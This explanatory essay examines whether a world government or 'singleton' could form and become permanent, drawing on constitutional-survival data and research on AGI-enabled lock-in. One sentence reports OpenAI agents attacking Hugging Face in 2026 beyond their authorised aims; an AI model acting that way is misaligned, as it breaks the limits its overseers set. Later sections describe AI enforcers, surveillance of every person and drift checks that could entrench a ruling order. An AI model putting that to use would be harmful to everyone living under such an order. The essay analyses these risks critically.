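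A technological breakthrough might produce a similar failure on a world scale. Suppose one power has 40 per cent of the world's military strength, so the others can stop it if they all unite. If a new weapon doubles the effectiveness of its forces, it has the equivalent of 80 against their 60, and even a coalition of all the others is too weak. Balancing is therefore strong evidence against easy conquest by ordinary means, but weaker evidence against conquest through the kind of sudden lead Bostrom has in mind.

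### Breaking away

A world state could also form and then split. Wendt thinks it would treat secession as a crime and have the power to prevent it, but he accepts that force has not always kept existing states together. He sees the break-up of the colonial empires as a step forward, because colonised peoples had to win recognition before they could freely join anything larger.

This may be true of many former colonies, but it makes the theory hard to test. If mergers bring a world state closer and break-ups prepare the way for one, no change in the number of countries can be evidence against the prediction. Patomäki adds that modern federations give reason for caution, because imposing common laws on unwilling members, especially by force, can make war more likely.

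A world union would also have no outside enemy. In William Riker's theory, leaders accept a federation because of a threat or the prospect of gain. Alesina and Spolaore's model predicts smaller countries when war becomes less likely. A successful world state might therefore weaken one of the main reasons for keeping it. Wendt suggests that the memory of past wars could take the place of an enemy, as modern Germany defines itself partly by its difference from the Nazi state. But that memory might not be reason enough for people born centuries later to obey a distant government.

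### Restraint without a ruler

Half of Wendt's argument rests on Deudney's work on weapons, but Deudney himself recommends something short of a world state. *Bounding Power* (2007) describes an alternative to both anarchy and rule from above, which he calls "negarchy". Its members bind one another so that none can attack the rest and no central authority can dominate them all. His main historical example is the American union before the Civil War, when the states had their own militias and the federal government had only a small army. The nuclear equivalent would be arms control that limits every government's ability to use nuclear weapons without giving a world ruler its own arsenal.

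Wendt would consider such an arrangement temporary, because a great power could still break its promises. The American example partly supports him, since eleven states tried to leave the union in 1860 and 1861 and a war decided the matter. But the union had lasted more than seventy years by then, and the dispute was mainly about slavery, so its failure does not show that mutual restraint must always fail. If mutual restraint did last and covered the whole world, Wendt's prediction would be wrong, but Bostrom's could still be right, because a code that members enforce on one another might satisfy his definition.

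### The distance between stars

Settlement beyond the solar system would make central rule much harder. Suppose colonists near Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun, rebel against Earth. News of the rebellion takes 4.2 years to reach Earth. A fleet sent immediately at a tenth of the speed of light arrives 42 years later, when most of the original rebels may have died of old age. Colonies hundreds of light years away would be independent in practice, even if their constitutions placed them under Earth's rule.

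The order of events could therefore matter a great deal. A singleton that formed before people left the solar system could send its rules with them, perhaps in machines that enforced the same law in every colony without waiting for instructions. This would work only if the machines kept the same goals for thousands of years. If the colonies left first, a later singleton would have to persuade or conquer societies that had developed separately. Bostrom accepts that many singletons could coexist at distances too great for civilisations to affect one another.

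## When does a union become impossible to undo?

A singleton that took its laws to other stars would have to last far longer than any government has lasted. The Nazi regime, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, fell after twelve. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe four things that have brought down past regimes and argue that all four could stop mattering in a world with AGI.

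### What has ended past orders

The most obvious cause is foreign intervention. Germany lost a war, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

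Rulers also die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thinks this was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Death seems to matter less for how long rulers stay in power. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

New technology can change what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. People also revolt, and they may win because soldiers and officials join them or because they can defeat those who don't.

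### How long constitutions last

Written constitutions are a good record of how long political arrangements survive, because their start and end dates are usually clear. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, which left 192 in force. The mean lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19 per cent reached 50. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers, puts the halfway point at 19 years.

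A country's constitution and its political order can change separately. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 and stayed authoritarian under nearly all of them. When Chile returned to democracy, it kept General Pinochet's constitution, with large amendments.

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements of constitutions to a ruler who wants more power than the constitution allows. Such a ruler can obey the constitution, change it by its own rules or discard it. In 1937 Brazil's constitution barred President Vargas from re-election, and he declared it void. In the 1990s and 2000s, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia faced similar limits and had them amended instead. Coups and defeat in war make replacement more likely, but over half of constitutions survive even major shocks.

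Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, name three features that help a constitution to last:

- Inclusion means that many people take part in making it, so more of them will defend it.
- Flexibility means that people can adapt it, by amendment or through the courts.
- Specificity means that it covers its subjects in detail, which leaves less to dispute in a crisis.

The 2007 estimates suggest that flexibility matters most to how long a constitution survives. A constitution that was easy to amend had a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, against 13 per cent for one that was hard to amend. Public ratification helped in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum may show little about what people want.

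These figures come from comparing countries, so they do not prove that an easier amendment rule would save a particular constitution. Politicians who trust one another may both choose flexible rules and have less reason to replace their constitution. Written rules are also only a rough guide to how easily politicians can change a constitution in practice. The United States is a famous exception. Its constitution is the oldest still in force, although Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) find in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* that it has little of any of the three features.

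Norway's constitution of 1814 is the second oldest still in force, and Norwegians have amended it in 67 different years. They turned a monarchy with real power into a parliamentary government, let Jews enter the country in 1851 and gave all women the vote in 1913. An old constitution is weak evidence of lock-in, because a document that people can keep correcting may last for centuries while the values behind it change.

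### The arithmetic of survival

If an order has the same chance p of ending each year, it survives T years with a probability of

(1 − p)^T.

A constitution's estimated risk of ending in a given year peaks at 27 in 1,000 at age 15 and is about 20 in 1,000 at age 50, according to I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009). These rates look somewhat low, since half of all constitutions end within 19 years, which implies an average yearly risk of about 36 in 1,000. But even a risk of 20 in 1,000 is far too high for an order to last a thousand years.

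| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 50 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 1,000 | 36% | 1 in 600 million | practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 37% | practically never |
| 7 in 10 million | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

The formula assumes that the risk never changes. Will MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how rulers could reduce it over time. A world government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. MacAskill calls the point at which this can continue indefinitely "lock-in escape velocity".

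Suppose the yearly risk of an order ending starts at 2 per cent and halves every decade. The order's chance of surviving the first decade is 82 per cent, the second 90 per cent and the third 95 per cent. If the risk keeps halving, these chances approach 100 per cent so quickly that the order has about a 67 per cent chance of never ending. If the risk stayed at 2 per cent, the order would almost certainly end within a few centuries. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology to make an order permanent.

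### How AGI could preserve an order

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin with how founders could preserve their intentions. Founders can write down what they want, but the text won't cover questions they never considered. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers, for example, about a technology invented two thousand years later. Stored digital minds could answer such questions. The founders might store emulations of themselves, or an AI that had questioned them at length about difficult cases. If a river council's charter protected "fish", and someone later bred a fish that ate all the others, the council could start up the stored mind and ask what the founders would have wanted.

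The stored mind must also stay intact. Suppose each stored digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year. If the council keeps three copies and restores the majority value every year, the yearly chance of a lasting error in a given digit falls to about 3 in a million. With five copies, it falls to about 1 in 100 million, and more efficient codes do even better.

This works only if the copies fail independently, so the council would keep them on different continents. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. Toby Ord puts the chance that a natural disaster destroys humanity's prospects this century at about 1 in 10,000, or roughly 1 in a million a year. That is close to the rate an order needs for an even chance of lasting a million years. Machines should be harder to wipe out than people. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly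 by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the sky cleared.

The next step is to carry out the stored aims. Unlike human officials, who always have interests of their own, AI workers might have none. Their designers would first have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the aims they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the builders of a lasting order would face an easier version of this problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, its values would only need to be close to the intended ones, and a dominant institution could spend years studying each system without worrying that competitors would overtake it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 went well beyond their authorised aims, which suggests that developers have not solved even the easier version.

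Finally, the institution has to stop anyone else from overthrowing it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume it starts with unchallenged military and economic power. It could then assign a loyal AI to watch each person. Renting as much computing power as a human brain probably uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world economy produces. If the price fell a hundredfold, the annual cost would be $7 trillion. The institution might need much less surveillance, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

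### What the argument leaves open

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such an order is feasible, but not that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrives or that anyone is likely to build one. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution that they could not change after changing their minds. The three are most confident that such an order could last millions of years on Earth. They think it is more likely than not that one could last trillions of years, unless it met a powerful alien civilisation.

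An order like this need not be a tyranny, since it could prevent revolutions and still let people change the laws by voting. MacAskill counts a society as locked in even if those in power could reform it, as long as they never will.

### Would the values really stay the same?

People's values seem to be a tangle of habits and intuitions that experience can change. If AI systems' values are similar, they may drift as the systems learn. The institution could return each system to an earlier saved state before it drifted far, as the owner of Shulman's emulations would. For long tasks that need experience, unchanged copies could supervise the experienced ones. A majority vote among many copies would cancel random drift. But copies tend to share errors, so a vote would protect less against an argument that misled all of them in the same way.

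Deciding what counts as drift is harder. Imagine that the founders of the river council wanted plenty of fish to catch and believed that fish feel no pain. Later research shows that fish do feel pain, and a copy of the founders' AI concludes that the towns should stop fishing. The copy may have lost the founders' values, or it may have applied them to a fact the founders did not know.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving the evidence to several fresh copies in different orders. If their conclusions depend on the order, something other than the evidence is affecting them. Less-informed copies could also check whether the new conclusion breaks a rule they never wanted broken. If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose a safe but inferior option and avoid the question in future. At the extreme, it could stop all research in philosophy and technology. It would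 then face few new situations, but it might fail to leave Earth before the ageing Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

Careful reflection might instead lead every kind of mind to the same ethics. An order could then keep different values only by refusing to reflect.

Competition might also undo a fixed order. Robin Hanson describes a future in which space colonists vary widely and those who spread fastest prevail. An institution that rejected better AI because it feared drift would fall behind such colonists. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that an institution that already dominates has no competitors to fall behind. This reply works only if the institution gains control before any colonists leave.

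In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson also complains that MacAskill's account of lock-in mixes different things together. Values might stop changing because a ruler fixes them, because competition eliminates all but one set, or because people come to agree. Resisting a ruler would not prevent the other two.

### What unification removes

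A bad singleton would lack the outside checks that Bostrom listed: rivals, better examples and places to emigrate. Elkins and colleagues provide some evidence that examples matter. A country was more likely to replace its constitution when its neighbours had recently adopted new ones, although new constitutions in the world as a whole made replacement less likely.

But unification alone does not make an order permanent. Suppose an order has a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, and half of that risk comes from abroad. Unification reduces the risk to 1 per cent, which raises the order's median lifespan from 34 years to 69. To last a million years, the order would also have to deal with succession, revolt and new technology. The danger in the AGI argument is that AGI could reduce all of these risks at once.

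An order could also become permanent without covering the whole world. MacAskill points out that one country could fix its own constitution in this way, and that two countries could bind themselves with a treaty that AI systems enforced on both sides. If defence became much easier than attack, many separate orders could each last indefinitely. Their people could at least compare them, but might be unable to leave the bad ones.

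### Lock-in by design and lock-in by feedback

A ruler who stores his values in an AI and gives it an army is deliberately locking those values in. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of it. A ruler who could choose the values of new citizens would not need to watch them, because they would never want to rebel.

Values can also become fixed without anyone planning it. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If ethics advances the same way, parents who could choose their children's values might stop moral progress just by choosing the views everyone around them already held.

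In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study another unplanned route. People adopt opinions from a language model, and developers train the next model on what those people write. The new model repeats the opinions back to the people, who become more confident in them.

In the mathematical version, one AI adviser and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number, such as the number of fish in a river. At each step, every person makes a rough measurement and tells the adviser their estimate and how sure they are of it. The adviser combines these reports and announces the result. Each person then treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it includes their earlier estimate. They therefore count the same measurement twice and report their next estimate with more confidence, and the adviser counts the measurement again.

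Two numbers determine how strong this loop is. The adviser gives each person's confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's confidence a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means as much as their own. Confidence that goes once round the loop comes back multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, old estimates gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of settling on the right number. With 100 people, weights of 0.09 give 0.81, so after ten trips round the loop an early measurement has only 12 per cent of its original weight. Weights of 0.11 give 1.21, so after the same ten trips its weight has grown almost sevenfold.

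Even millions of users might not exceed the threshold, because the adviser would probably give each person less weight as the number of users grew. If it gave each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the total would be λ₂, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the adviser more than they trusted themselves.

### What the evidence on feedback shows

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The agents held opinions taken from an internet forum on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an authority, which ran on the same model and based its answers on the agents' opinions. On all four topics, the agents' views narrowed from a wide range to a tight cluster near one extreme. But the agents were copies of one model and received no new evidence, so the simulation could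 not test whether their final opinion would have survived contrary facts.

For evidence about real people, the researchers used a year of conversations between 167,062 users and older versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in the users' own messages. For ideas about morality, politics and religion, variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

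The researchers do not know why the drops occurred, and describe the evidence as preliminary. Something else may have changed on the same dates. The range of ideas can also narrow without people agreeing, as when two people spend a year arguing about one law. The data give a reason to watch for lock-in by feedback, but do not show that it has happened.

### Ways to keep a union open to change

Amendment rules have the most historical evidence behind them. If six of ten river towns can change the catch limit, they can correct a mistake without breaking up the union. But a town that scraps half its boats to meet the limit needs some assurance that the limit will still apply next year. Easy amendment also helps leaders who want to stay in power, such as presidents who had their term limits removed.

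A union could give its laws an expiry date. Elkins told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire often because the dead should not rule the living. With an expiry date, a law that nobody defends lapses without a repeal vote. But cooperation can weaken as the date approaches. If the river treaty might end in December, a town has less to lose by cheating in November.

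A right to leave protects members from a union that has gone wrong, and the fear of losing members gives the union a reason to behave well. But the right also lets each member threaten to leave. Suppose one of ten towns leaves and takes 50 tonnes of fish more than its old limit, which leaves the river with 100 tonnes less later. The ten towns share that loss equally, so the leaver gains 40 tonnes overall and the other nine lose 90 between them. They would be better off giving the town anything up to 90 tonnes to stay, but every other town could then make the same threat. In a world union, a right to leave would mean little without somewhere to go. Unclaimed space might be the only such place, and a dominant institution would have a strong reason to close it off.

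Dividing power makes it harder for one leader to take over, and Bednar's overlapping safeguards are one way to do this. But each extra veto also protects whatever rules already exist. If a change needs the approval of three independent bodies, and each has a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, it passes only 34 per cent of the time. This helps prevent the abolition of elections, but it also makes it harder to repair a bad law that the same three bodies once approved.

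Elinor Ostrom favoured many overlapping centres of authority. Each river town might choose its own nets, a district of five towns might choose the closed month, and a river council might set the total catch. The towns could then compare results and copy what worked, which restores some of the examples they lose when they unify. This system is slower in an emergency, and each centre may wait for another to act. If fish swim between two districts with different closed months, each district could catch the fish that the other is trying to protect.

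A union could also wait before making any choice that is hard to reverse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a society that first makes itself safe, then spends centuries deciding what it values, and commits itself only as it becomes more confident. But somebody has to keep order during the wait. A government that can stop every rival from making a permanent choice for a few centuries probably has the power to make such a choice itself, and MacAskill's escape velocity shows how a temporary government could become permanent. Rivals who do not trust it may also rush to act before the waiting period begins.

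### Commitments that should be hard to undo

Some rules need to be more secure than this. If a weapon could destroy civilisation, a ban on it has to hold every year, because nobody could repair the damage from a single failure. Suppose the ban comes up for renewal every 20 years, with a 95 per cent chance of passing each time. The ban then has a 77 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Basic rights raise a similar problem, since a majority that removes its opponents' right to vote may never have to face them in an election again.

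The case for making a rule permanent is strongest when breaking it would do irreversible harm and keeping it by mistake would do little harm. A ban on one kind of weapon may meet this test, but a permanent choice of religion or economic system does not. The union could make the ban very hard to repeal and leave its other laws open to ordinary amendment.

The means of enforcing a rule are harder to limit than the rule itself. Inspectors who can find a hidden weapon anywhere in the world can also find a dissident. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that once a society has set up central enforcement, making other things permanent may take little extra effort. A safer ban would limit what the inspectors may look for and have several independent bodies watch them, but someone determined to cheat would then have more places to hide.

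Legal protection has the same weakness, because drafters can use it for any rule. Norway's 1814 constitution forbade amendments that contradicted its principles, and many later constitutions have clauses that nobody may lawfully change. Ginsburg and Melton give the recent example of Fiji's 2013 constitution, whose unamendable clauses grant immunity from prosecution, including to people who took part in the country's coups.
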